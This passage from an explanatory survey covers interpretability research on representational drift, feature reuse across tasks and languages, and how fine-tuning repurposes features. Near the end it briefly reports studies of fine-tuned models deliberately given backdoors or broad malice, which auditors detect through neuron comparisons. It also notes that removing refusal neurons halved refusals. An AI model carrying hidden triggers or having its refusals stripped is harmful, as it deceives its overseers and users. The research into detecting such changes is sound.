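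An intervention would be more convincing. Researchers could take a checkpoint where a neuron detects "iy" but not yet "diy" and continue training from it on two versions of the same data, one with every "diy" removed. If the neuron comes to detect "do it yourself" by way of "diy", it should do so later or not at all in the run without "diy". If it comes to detect the phrase only because it had room for an unrelated feature, removing "diy" should make little difference. A third run, with an unrelated word of similar frequency removed, would show how much the neuron's triggers vary even when "diy" stays in the data. The researchers would have to repeat this for many neurons, because a network could acquire some triggers by growth and others by superposition.

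## How a concept can persist while its neurons change

When a neuron stops responding to a concept, the network may have lost the concept, or other neurons may have taken over. Neuroscientists have often seen other neurons take over in animals, and they call this *representational drift*. The neurons that respond to a familiar smell or place change over days or weeks, while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Artificial networks drift too, and researchers can follow the drift more closely there because they can save every weight and remove any neuron.

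### Telling drift from forgetting, new meanings and noise

Performance stays stable during drift, which distinguishes it from learning and forgetting. A drifting concept also keeps responding to the same inputs. If a set of neurons responded to all plural nouns at one checkpoint but only to plural subjects at a later one, its meaning would have changed, so this would be repurposing rather than drift. Repurposing can't be ruled out by stable accuracy, since Bayazit and colleagues saw features in Pythia become more abstract after accuracy had levelled off.

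Measurement noise and temporary fluctuation can both look like drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) excludes temporary fluctuation by requiring that the changes accumulate over time. Suppose two measurements of one checkpoint agree on 84% of a concept's neurons, and checkpoints 1,000 steps apart agree on 70%. If checkpoints 50,000 steps apart also agree on 70%, the neurons are fluctuating around a fixed set. If they agree on only 40%, the changes are accumulating, as drift requires.

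### A direction that rotates while the output stays the same

A network can drift because many settings of its weights compute the same thing. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents "plural" with the direction (1, 0) and "animal" with (0, 1). A probe for plurals reads the first number and answers "plural" if it is above 0.5. Further training then rotates the activations by 53 degrees, so that "plural" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "animal" has (−0.8, 0.6):

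| Word | Activation before | Activation after | Old probe's reading | Refitted probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) | −0.2 | 1 |
| dog | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | 0 |
| cars | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| car | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The old probe now gets "dogs" wrong. A probe refitted to the new activations uses the weights (0.6, 0.8) and gets all four words right. If the weights of the next layer rotate in the same way, the network's output doesn't change. After a rotation of 90 degrees, "plural" would move entirely from the first neuron to the second, and the old probe would classify every word as singular.

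Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived all the weight settings that solve a given task in a two-layer linear network. When they simulated a random walk among these solutions, a probe fitted at the start soon failed, although the network's outputs stayed the same.

ReLU layers can't rotate this freely, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but they have other kinds of freedom. For example, replacing a neuron with two copies, each with half the outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. Braun and colleagues also adjusted a trained digit classifier until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted label of every training image stayed the same. They searched for this solution deliberately, so it shows what is possible rather than what ordinary training does. Small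 weights leave much less freedom. In the linear network, solutions with the smallest possible weights differ only by rotations and reflections, which preserve the similarities between inputs.

### Three speeds in a code model

Wilam measured drift in OpenCoder-1.5B for 169 constructs, which are pieces of Python such as the `for` loop, the function `len` and list comprehensions. For each construct, Wilam compared how every neuron responded to a token when it played its grammatical role and when it appeared in a string, a comment or a name. The 5% of neurons with the largest differences, 7,373 in all, make up the construct's neuron set. Wilam used the 16% turnover between repeated measurements of one checkpoint as the unit of noise for changes in the sets.

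Behaviour settled first. Wilam measured the model's loss on 16 constructs, at positions where the grammar requires or strongly suggests the next token, such as the colon after `for x in y`. This loss reached its floor within 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training. Over the rest of training, which ended at two trillion tokens, it stayed flat in 20 of the 24 measured series and rose in the other four. The model still had room to improve on these constructs, because its final loss was about 2.5 nats where code reuses a name that the construct introduced, such as the loop variable.

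Meanwhile, the model came to rely more on the current neuron sets. Removing a construct's set raised the loss by a median of 0.06 nats more than removing random neurons at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. The increase between 4 and 84 billion tokens is better supported than the later one. The number of constructs, out of 16, whose sets raised the loss more when removed than any of 320 random sets grew from 2 at 4 billion tokens to 8 at 84 billion, and was still 8 at the end. The 95% intervals for the two later medians also overlap heavily (0.03 to 0.66 and 0.10 to 0.70).

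Membership of the neuron sets never settled for any of the 169 constructs. The table gives the median share of a set that had been replaced by a later checkpoint, after subtracting the noise:

| Distance between checkpoints | Part of training | Earliest pair | Latest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | First 84 billion tokens | 54% | 19% |
| 20,000–30,000 steps | After 84 billion tokens | 40% | 30% |
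| 50,000–100,000 steps | After 84 billion tokens | 53% | 35% |

The change slowed, but at the end it was still about twice the noise over 20,000–30,000 steps. This result doesn't depend on the 5% cutoff, since no construct settled at any of the six cutoffs Wilam tried.

### Would the study have noticed if the neurons had settled?

Wilam had predicted that most constructs would settle. The original detection rule falsely showed 12 of them settling at the same late checkpoint, because it compared the last checkpoints over shorter distances than the earlier ones. Wilam tightened the rule and, since a stricter rule can miss real cases, tested it by adding artificial settling points to the measured curves.

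The new rule detected 99% of abrupt stops at every point tested from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, and raised no false alarms in 338 unaltered curves. It also detected nearly all gradual stops up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 trillion or later. The result rules out an abrupt settling over most of training, but not a slow approach to a fixed set near the end. The slowing in the table is compatible with such an approach.

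### Old neurons lose their role, but many come back

At the end of training, Wilam removed the neuron sets measured at 84 billion tokens, which by then shared only 14% of their members with the current sets. This raised the loss by a median of 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons did (interval −0.01 to 0.42), and by a median of 0.28 nats less than removing the current sets did. If the model had still depended on the old neurons, removing them should have done about as much damage as removing the current ones.

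The constructs' function had therefore mostly moved to other neurons, though for some constructs the move was probably incomplete. For 4 of the 14 constructs tested, the old set did more damage than any of the 320 random sets, which would be very unlikely if its neurons no longer mattered.

Neurons that left a set also tended to return. In 57% of 18 million departures between neighbouring checkpoints, the neuron was back in the same set at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% for control neurons that were outside the set at the same moment. In over 92% of departures, the neuron's response fell by more than the noise, so small movements around the cutoff don't explain this pattern.

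So some of the turnover is fluctuation rather than drift in the strict sense. But the sets as a whole did not return to an earlier state. For 167 of the 169 constructs, each checkpoint's set was most similar to the set at the checkpoint immediately before or after it. Wilam concludes that each construct has a lasting pool of neurons able to carry it, and that the set in use at any time is a changing sample from this pool.

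The overlap between the neuron sets for the indented and unindented `for` tokens grew from 44% to 59% of the possible maximum, which was typical. Overlap increased for all 12 constructs with such pairs of tokens, ending between 44% for `match` and 71% for `try`, but no pair merged. Sets for different constructs mostly moved apart, with overlap falling by more than the noise in 80% of pairs. Purely random reshuffling of neurons would not be expected to bring two tokens for the same construct together while separating different constructs.

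### What stays the same when a feature persists

These results need not contradict the long-lived features that Ge and colleagues found in Pythia, because a crosscoder can follow a feature whose direction changes. Wilam's method registers a change whenever a different set of neurons responds most strongly to a concept, even if the concept is as easy to read as before. Linear probes read the constructs with median accuracy above 99% at all three trained checkpoints where Wilam ran them.

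*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that many features in Pythia-410M kept changing direction after their meaning had become stable, and that the directions settled only late in training. The researchers trained a sequence of sparse autoencoders on the model's checkpoints, starting each one from the previous one's weights so that a latent would keep its place in the dictionary. They judged a feature's meaning from the texts that activated it most. Because they trained the autoencoder further at every checkpoint, some of the change in direction could come from the autoencoder rather than the model. Comparing two autoencoders trained this way on the same checkpoint would show how much.

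The number of neurons in a set may also matter. Wilam cites a study of subject-verb agreement in Pythia in which a few dozen neurons, chosen for their estimated effect on the answer, largely persisted after early training. A set of 7,373 neurons chosen for their responses will include many that contribute little, and those may change more easily. Wilam found only slight evidence of this. Over long distances, the strongest responses kept their relative order a little better than the weak ones.

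### Features that move between layers

In image models, a feature can also change layers. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small 12-layer vision transformer for 300 passes through a dataset with 1,000 image classes. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer at each checkpoint they examined, then searched for each autoencoder's features in all the others.

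Järve and colleagues searched for each feature in two ways, because each can miss a feature that is still there. Applying the original autoencoder to another layer fails if the feature has rotated, as the old probe did in the table of dogs and cars. Looking for the best match in the other layer's own autoencoder fails if that autoencoder didn't learn the feature. They kept the higher of the two scores. They counted a feature as migrating if the similarity-weighted average of the layers where they could detect it moved by more than one layer.

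Most migration happened early in training and went towards shallower layers. Where migration was strongest, features moved by about 2.5 layers on average. At most 4% of the features from any one layer and checkpoint moved deeper. Features in the deeper layers stabilised sooner and more completely. A second dataset with ten broad classes gave a similar overall pattern.

This is good evidence that a feature needn't stay in the layer where it first appeared, but weaker evidence of drift. The network was still improving during most of the migration, so the movement may have been part of learning. The measurements also show only where a feature can be read, which may differ from where the network uses it. Residual connections carry information forward, so later layers can contain a feature that an early layer computed. Ablating the feature in each layer would show whether the computation had moved.

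### Drift while a network learns new tasks

Researchers can test what allows drift by training networks on one task after another. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) taught an image classifier 20 tasks of five classes each. After each task, they showed it the same test images from the first one. They compared four training methods:

| Method | What it protects | Earlier tasks | Representation of the first task |
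|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | Quickly forgotten | Changed along with performance |
| Replay | Performance on stored examples from earlier tasks | Best retained | Drifted steadily |
| Learning without forgetting | The network's previous outputs | Partly retained | Drifted at an intermediate rate |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Weights that mattered for earlier tasks | Network learned later tasks poorly | Almost frozen |

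With replay, the similarities between images changed much less than the activations for each image, as would happen if all the activations rotated together. A recurrent network trained with replay on 18 cognitive tasks behaved similarly. Its accuracy on earlier tasks almost always stayed at 95% or higher, while the correlation between its early and late activity on one task fell to 0.59.

Si and Qin then added a penalty for changing the first task's representation during replay. A stronger penalty reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task intact, but the network did worse on new tasks. This doesn't show that drift itself helps learning, because the penalty may have blocked weight changes that the new tasks needed and that caused drift as a side effect.

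### How close the parallel with animal brains is

Van der Veldt and colleagues review evidence of drift in rodents, monkeys, humans, songbirds and zebrafish. Drift is strongest in the hippocampus, a region important for recent memories, and usually slower in areas for sensing and movement. But bats flying fixed routes have very stable spatial responses, and some monkey neurons that respond to faces keep their preferences for months. As in the code model, the information researchers can read from a large population of neurons is often much more stable than any single neuron's response.

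The parallel between brains and artificial networks is weaker for what speeds up or slows down drift. In the brain's smell cortex, responses to familiar smells drift more slowly than those to unfamiliar ones. In the hippocampus, repeatedly returning an animal to the same place speeds up drift. Wilam found no relation between how often a construct occurs in code and how fast its neurons change. One experiment that van der Veldt and colleagues cite found that new environments slowed drift in mice, while a study of artificial networks suggested that new tasks speed it up.

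Animal experiments are also harder to control. An animal never has exactly the same experience twice, and its synapses are replaced even when it isn't learning. Si and Qin therefore say that replay in their networks is compatible with drift in the cortex, but don't claim that the two share a mechanism.

### What might cause it

The most precise explanation comes from Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*. They studied a linear network that has already learned to reproduce its input. The weight settings with the lowest loss form a continuous surface. Each training example pushes the weights slightly off the surface, and gradient descent pulls them back. Nothing pulls them back along the surface, so they wander across it at random and the hidden representations rotate. For random inputs with $n$ independent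 dimensions, the speed of this wandering is

$$D = \frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{16\,(1-\gamma)}\,(n-1)(n+2)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ the strength of weight decay. Halving the learning rate makes $D$ eight times smaller. With no weight decay, $D$ is zero, because the network can then fit every example perfectly and the gradients vanish.

The theory also predicts that drift is slower for inputs that appear often, as happens in the smell cortex, and that its speed is constant when the learning rate is constant. In the code model, however, frequency made no difference, and drift slowed even at a constant learning rate. In the one layer that Wilam examined, the weights' movement over 20,000–30,000 steps fell from about 65% of what a free random walk would produce to about 30%. Gradient noise could still be a source of movement, but something must increasingly confine it.

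Wilam considers several other causes:

- **Equivalent solutions.** Many sets of neurons may be able to do the same job, with training moving among them. This fits the stable probes, the old sets' loss of function and the returning neurons, and Wilam considers it the best supported. It explains why the changes do so little harm better than it explains what drives them.
- **Displacement by new learning.** Other constructs may take over a construct's neurons. Turnover was slightly higher where other sets grew more, but neurons that belonged to many sets changed least, which is the opposite of what competition would predict.
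- **Growth into related meanings.** In Cammarata's account of how a neuron grows, a neuron that leaves one construct's set might be expected to respond more to related constructs. It first seemed to, but the effect disappeared once Wilam corrected for tokens that the test prompts had in common.
- **Weight decay.** This remains untested, because OpenCoder's developers did not publish their setting for it.

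Drift may also come from input the network has learned to ignore. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) showed in several small networks that such input adds noise to the weight updates, which makes the representations of relevant input drift. Drift was faster when the irrelevant input varied more or had more dimensions. Most of the text around a Python keyword has little to do with the keyword, so the same thing could happen in a language model, but this still needs testing.

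The effect of the learning rate is also unknown. In a separate branch of OpenCoder's training, the developers lowered the learning rate and changed the mix of training data at the same time. The neuron sets changed more slowly for all 169 constructs, but either adjustment could be responsible. Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same text, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one.

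## How one concept is reused across tasks, languages and kinds of input

A network can reuse one representation for several purposes. For example, a feature that helps a model add 6 and 9 might also help it work out the year in an academic citation.

To demonstrate reuse, researchers have to change the shared part and show that both uses change as predicted. Overlapping activity isn't enough, because two tasks can activate the same neuron even if only one depends on it. Damage to both tasks isn't enough either, because removing a transformer's first layer would probably ruin both translation and arithmetic without showing that they share a concept. A good test therefore includes an unrelated task that the intervention should leave unharmed.

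### Unrelated tasks overlap too

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five language models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and exam questions. For each task, they looked for the *circuit*, the set of parts responsible for the model's behaviour. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt a task almost as much as removing its own. Removing its own lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points more with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 more with another. When the parts were single neurons, these gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

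In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, which probably do general work that every task needs. The circuits depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the circuits that one method found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

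Neurons are more specific to a task than attention heads and MLP blocks are, but which neurons matter varies more from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for an example also mattered for at least half of the task's other examples, compared with 78–89% of heads and MLP blocks. Sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tested them.

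Reuse is also harder to interpret when tasks have the same answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse between two tasks with yes-or-no answers, but notes that the shared parts might process the answer rather than the evidence for it.

### Attention heads shared by two tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model, on two tasks. In the first, the model had to complete sentences like "Ana and Tom went home. Tom gave a book to" with the name that occurs only once. In the second, it had to read a list of three coloured objects and give the colour of one of them.

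They traced both circuits by *path patching*, which replaces a head's output with its output on a slightly different prompt and measures the effect on one later component at a time. In the name task, some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. *Inhibition heads* then steer later *mover heads* away from "Tom", so the mover heads copy "Ana". In the colour task, mostly the same heads detect that the question repeats an object from the list, and *content gatherer heads* then direct the mover heads' attention. Of the 32 most important heads in the two circuits, 25 belonged to both. The name task alone used three inhibition heads and one *negative mover head*, which lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, and the colour task alone used three content gatherer heads.

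GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, although it always answered with a colour from the right list. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

That increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers needed the right answer to choose where the heads should attend. Changing the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1% by making the wrong colours less likely. Changing only the inhibition heads was more informative. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the answer, as expected from the circuit for names.

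The overlap that Li and Subramani found between unrelated tasks comes largely from MLP blocks, which Merullo and colleagues left out of their comparison. Merullo and colleagues also note that a published circuit for a "greater than" task in a smaller GPT-2 model has almost nothing in common with the name circuit. Their case would have been stronger if they had tested the same intervention on an unrelated task.

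Later studies suggest that how much is shared depends on how similar the tasks are. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), two ways of prompting for the same task shared 73% of their "lexical task heads", while unrelated tasks often used different heads. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) looked for the heads that make models reuse material from the prompt. Searches based on different relations between words returned different sets of heads, but these sets repeatedly included the same group, whose effect carried over to other kinds of relation.

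### The same heads in different roles

An attention head can be active in two tasks but help with only one. On the colour task, replacing the inhibition heads' outputs with those from another prompt improved GPT-2 Medium's preference for the right answer by about 1–3%. It is harder to say what is reused when a head helps with both tasks but carries different information in each.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models three numbered facts about which links exist between three points, then asked about Fact 1 or Fact 2. A simplified attention head shows how the same weights could serve both questions. Suppose the head compares a query vector with a key for each of these two facts, (4, 0) for Fact 1 and (0, 4) for Fact 2, and reads +1 from a fact if its link is present and −1 if it is absent. In this example, the link in Fact 1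 is present and the link in Fact 2 is absent. When the question is about Fact 1, the query is (1, 0) and the match scores are 4 and 0, so the head puts 98% of its attention on Fact 1 and outputs 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, for "present". Adding (−1, 1) changes the query to (0, 1), which moves that attention to Fact 2 and changes the output to −0.96, for "absent".

Mohapatra and Bassett ran a similar experiment on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B. They calculated the average difference between early activations for the question about Fact 1 and the question about Fact 2. Without changing the written question, they added this difference when the question asked about Fact 1 and subtracted it when the question asked about Fact 2. Both models then answered the other question on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, and stayed correct on all 512 where the answers were the same. Random changes to the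 activations did not change any answers.

The researchers also measured how strongly two heads responded to each fact. Although the written question was still about Fact 1, Fact 2's share of the response rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma and by 69 and 92 in Qwen. Neither head controlled the answer alone, since restoring one head's original output undid at most 1.6% of the shift towards the other answer.

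Whether these heads changed roles depends on how we describe the role. The description "carry the fact that the question asks about" fits both tasks, while "report whether Fact 1 is true" fits only one. The heads are reused under either description, but their output doesn't represent the same concept in both tasks.

A head's effect on later heads can also change with the task state. Mohapatra and Bassett predicted how a later head would respond to a change in an earlier one, using either the relationship measured in the current task state or an average over both states. Compared with the average, the current state's relationship reduced the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen, so the evidence for this change is much stronger in Gemma.

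### Features shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, studied features instead of heads. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features led to the answer. They then made three changes:

- **Operation:** They replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
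- **Word:** They replaced the features for "small" with English features for "hot". The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- **Language:** They replaced the features that detect the prompt's language. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

These results meet the standard of proof well because the same set of features changed the answer as predicted in each of three languages. But the synonym features had to be made six times as strong as in the prompt they came from, which pushed the model well outside its normal range.

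The sharing is also partial. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers called multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified circuits. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. The shared features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones, which makes English something like the model's default. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reviews later studies, which also find that some components are shared across languages and others are specific to one.

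Claude 3.5 Haiku also reuses features across different kinds of text. One feature helps it add numbers ending in 6 and 9, as in 36 + 59. The same feature is active when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If volume 1 came out in 1960, volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

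### Whether languages share features from the start

A model could form separate features for each language that later converge, or form shared ones from the beginning. Riemenschneider and Frank's study of BLOOM supports convergence, since the neurons for a concept overlapped more between languages as training went on. The study's probes for identifying a text's language also became less accurate, falling to 57% in the first layer by step 400,000. But the probes' early success doesn't rule out shared concepts at that stage, because one activation can carry both the language and a concept that doesn't depend on it.

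In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tested for shared concepts by intervening on the activations of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages, at 26 checkpoints. In one example, the model is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers replace its activations with the average of those recorded while it translated "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. If the model writes "moulin", French for "mill", the average must carry the concept in a form the model can use to produce French.

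In tests on 256 pairs of concepts, for most pairs of languages, the intervention produced the new concept at least as accurately as the model normally translated it, even at early checkpoints. Sharing between languages continued to improve during training and depended on how much text the model had seen in each language.

Körner and colleagues checked the translations by hand and found that some of the intervention's improvement in score over normal translation came from making the model translate words it would otherwise have copied, rather than from better knowledge of either language. In normal translation, the model sometimes copied the French word "coin", which means "corner", straight into English.

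The two studies may not conflict, because "early" means different things in them. EuroLLM trained on 4 trillion tokens, so its 26 checkpoints are on average about 150 billion tokens apart, which is half of Pythia's training text. Separate features could have formed and converged before the first checkpoint. The methods also differ, since Riemenschneider and Frank compared lists of individual neurons, while Körner and colleagues replaced whole activations, which can carry a shared direction even if the most responsive neurons differ. The best evidence therefore suggests that sharing begins early and grows, but it doesn't establish whether separate features came first. Answering this would require applying Körner and colleagues' intervention to checkpoints from the first few billion tokens.

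*Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* found that BLOOM checkpoints with more neuron overlap between languages were also better at applying skills learned in one language to another. This correlation suggests that overlap matters for transfer, but both could simply increase with training.

### Photographs, drawings and written names

The best-known example of a concept shared across kinds of input comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues described neurons that respond to the same person or character in several forms. One neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and images of the word "spider".

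All of these inputs are images, including the written word, so the finding shows that one image network connects how a thing looks with how its written name looks. It doesn't show that a neuron responds to both images and ordinary text. The researchers also stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Written words and objects can therefore influence the same decision, but this experiment changed the input rather than a neuron. A direct test would remove the Spider-Man neuron and check whether CLIP gets worse at recognising him in photographs, drawings and writing, but not at recognising Batman.

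### Shared dynamics in networks that learn 15 tasks

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024, *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*) trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks adapted from experiments on animals and people. In one task, MemoryPro, the network sees a direction, remembers it and then responds in that direction. In MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction.

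Driscoll and colleagues analysed the networks by their *fixed points*, the states that a network stays in while its input is constant. A *dynamical motif* is a pattern of activity around a set of fixed points that carries out one computation. In a network that learned both memory tasks, the fixed points for memory formed a ring, with each place on the ring storing one response direction. A 90-degree stimulus in MemoryAnti moves the network to the place for 270 degrees, as does a 270-degree stimulus in MemoryPro. When the researchers gradually changed the input that specifies the task, the ring persisted at every intermediate value, which suggests that both tasks use the same ring.

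They also removed groups of units in a network trained on all 15 tasks. Removing a group that was active during delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response. This is strong evidence of reuse because the test covered both tasks that should depend on the group and tasks that shouldn't.

Another experiment tested whether a network could use its motifs for a new task. The researchers trained networks on other tasks, froze all the existing weights, and trained only the weights from the input that signals MemoryAnti. Networks that had learned one task that required responding in the opposite direction and another that required memory learned MemoryAnti about as well as networks that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to respond in the opposite direction took much longer to learn it.

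Three of the 15 tasks had at least one stage whose motifs did not resemble those of any other task. One of these tasks requires the network to respond immediately in the opposite direction. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025) has since adopted the 15 tasks as a test set for methods that analyse neural activity, partly because researchers already know something about the motifs these networks share.

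### Why networks share parts, and when they keep them separate

Riemenschneider and Frank attribute sharing between languages to limited capacity, since one shared representation of "house" takes less space than a separate one for each language. If this were the main cause, larger models should share less, but two results count against that. Driscoll and colleagues found shared motifs even in networks almost ten times as large, with no noise to make the tasks harder. Anthropic reports that sharing between languages increases with model size, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features that a smaller model does.

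Common structure in the data offers another explanation, because gradient descent learns a pattern faster when more examples push the weights in the same direction. The theory of deep linear networks shows how. Suppose a network learns which tokens tend to follow "house" and its Spanish equivalent, "casa":

| Next token | After "house" | After "casa" |
|---|---|---|
| door | 1 | 0 |
| puerta | 0 | 1 |
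| € | 1 | 1 |

Without the last row, the two words have nothing in common, so their representations stay at right angles. Adding the row gives the pattern common to both words a strength of √3 (about 1.73), while the contrast between them has strength 1. With the earlier settings ($\tau = 1$, $a_0 = 0.01$), the common pattern reaches half its final strength at about $t = 1.49$ and the contrast at about $t = 2.30$. The cosine similarity between the two representations rises from 0 to about 0.68, then falls to 0.27 as the network learns the contrast.

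One shared token is therefore enough to produce partial sharing, even with no limit on capacity. But the timing in this example doesn't match BLOOM, where overlap between languages generally grew during training. Real models also learn from far more than single pairs of words, so the example shows only that common structure can cause sharing, not how much of the sharing in real models it explains.

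Driscoll and colleagues suggest that networks share motifs across tasks because the tasks have subtasks in common. Sharing is less useful when two tasks require different computations.

Penalties on the weights can also make tasks share less of a network. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks on five calculations at once, such as $a+b$, $ab$ and $a^2$. They scored each layer by how strongly the influence of its important weights was concentrated on single tasks. An L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to zero, raised the score in the deepest hidden layer from 0.28 to 0.88, while the first layer remained largely shared. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights without removing them, separated the tasks much less.

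Early layers probably stay shared because all five calculations start from the same two numbers. The design may favour separation in the deepest layer because it is closest to the outputs, which are separate for each calculation. With the L1 penalty, the deepest layer's score rose from 0.52 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.88 after 5,000. These networks therefore shared less as training went on, the reverse of what Riemenschneider and Frank describe for languages in BLOOM.

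## How further training repurposes existing concepts

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further. In *fine-tuning*, gradient descent continues on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as examples of helpful answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Both start from a network that already has many features, so training can adjust an existing feature instead of building a new one.

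### Five outcomes for a feature

Suppose a pretrained model has a sarcasm feature that fires on mocking reviews and makes scornful words more likely. Further training can change the model's features in five ways:

| Outcome | Example | Measurement that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | The feature fires more strongly on the same mocking reviews. | Its activation on texts that already triggered it |
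| New triggers | It also fires on ordinary questions. | The texts that activate it, before and after |
| New effects | It now makes the model give bad advice. | The change in output when researchers add or remove the feature, before and after |
| Overwriting | The model no longer distinguishes mocking reviews from sincere ones. | A probe refitted after training, which fails where the earlier probe succeeded |
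| A new feature | The model gains a feature for a made-up password. | The three tests for an internal concept, which fail before and succeed after |

Further training repurposes a concept only when it gives the concept new triggers or new effects, though several outcomes of training can occur together. Researchers have to refit the probe to show that a feature was overwritten, because the old probe also fails when the feature has only changed direction.

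Many studies measure only the change in a feature's average activation, which doesn't distinguish between the first two outcomes. Suppose the sarcasm feature activates with strength 2 on 10 of 100 tokens, for an average of 0.2, and fine-tuning raises the average to 0.4. It might now activate with strength 4 on the same 10 tokens, or with strength 2 on 20 tokens.

A dictionary from before fine-tuning can also make a new feature look like an old one. Suppose the dictionary has a single latent with the direction (1, 0), and fine-tuning creates a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8). When the new feature has strength 1, the old latent activates at 0.6 and so appears to have become stronger. The rest of the activation vector, (0, 0.8), ends up in the reconstruction error, so anyone who looks only at the latents will miss it.

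### Base models and their chat versions

Early studies by Jain and colleagues and by Prakash and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning keeps and adjusts a model's existing mechanisms. In *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders*, Minder and Dumas (2025) treated this as a hypothesis that still lacked conclusive evidence.

Researchers can look for new features directly by training a crosscoder on a base model and its chat version, because each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model. But many latents that seem to exist only in the chat model are artefacts of the L1 penalty. Latents exclusive to one model also tend to fire often and on unrelated things. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread attributes this to competition for a limited number of latents, since a shared latent helps reconstruct the activations of both models and an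 exclusive one helps with only one.

Minder and Dumas still found understandable latents specific to the chat model when they used a crosscoder that avoids the L1 penalty. Some respond to false information or personal questions, and several concern refusals. Chat training therefore seems to create some features, or at least to strengthen ones that were too weak to detect. The number of such latents also depends on the dictionary's size and random seed, so it isn't a reliable measure of how many concepts are new.

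Refusal may also be a case of an existing concept gaining a new effect. In instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, removing a small set of neurons cut refusals on a standard test by more than half. The base models have a similar structure in their late layers, but steering its neurons changed only the content of the text, without producing refusals. Instruction tuning seems to have linked refusal to a distinction already present in the base models.

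### Comparing neurons one by one

Individual neurons are easier to match than latents, because a neuron keeps its place in the network during fine-tuning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version. Researchers had deliberately given these fine-tuned models unusual behaviours. Some had backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. Others had become broadly malicious after narrow training, or had picked up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output.

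Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning led researchers to conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. The comparison also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours from the weights. This evidence for repurposing is direct because it doesn't depend on whether a dictionary learned the right latents. However, the comparison only works if a neuron's function is recognisable in both models, and a concept can move to other neurons while behaviour stays the same.

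Models trained to have one quirk may also be unusually easy to study. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. They warn that such models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training, such as chat models.

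### Separating new text from a new model

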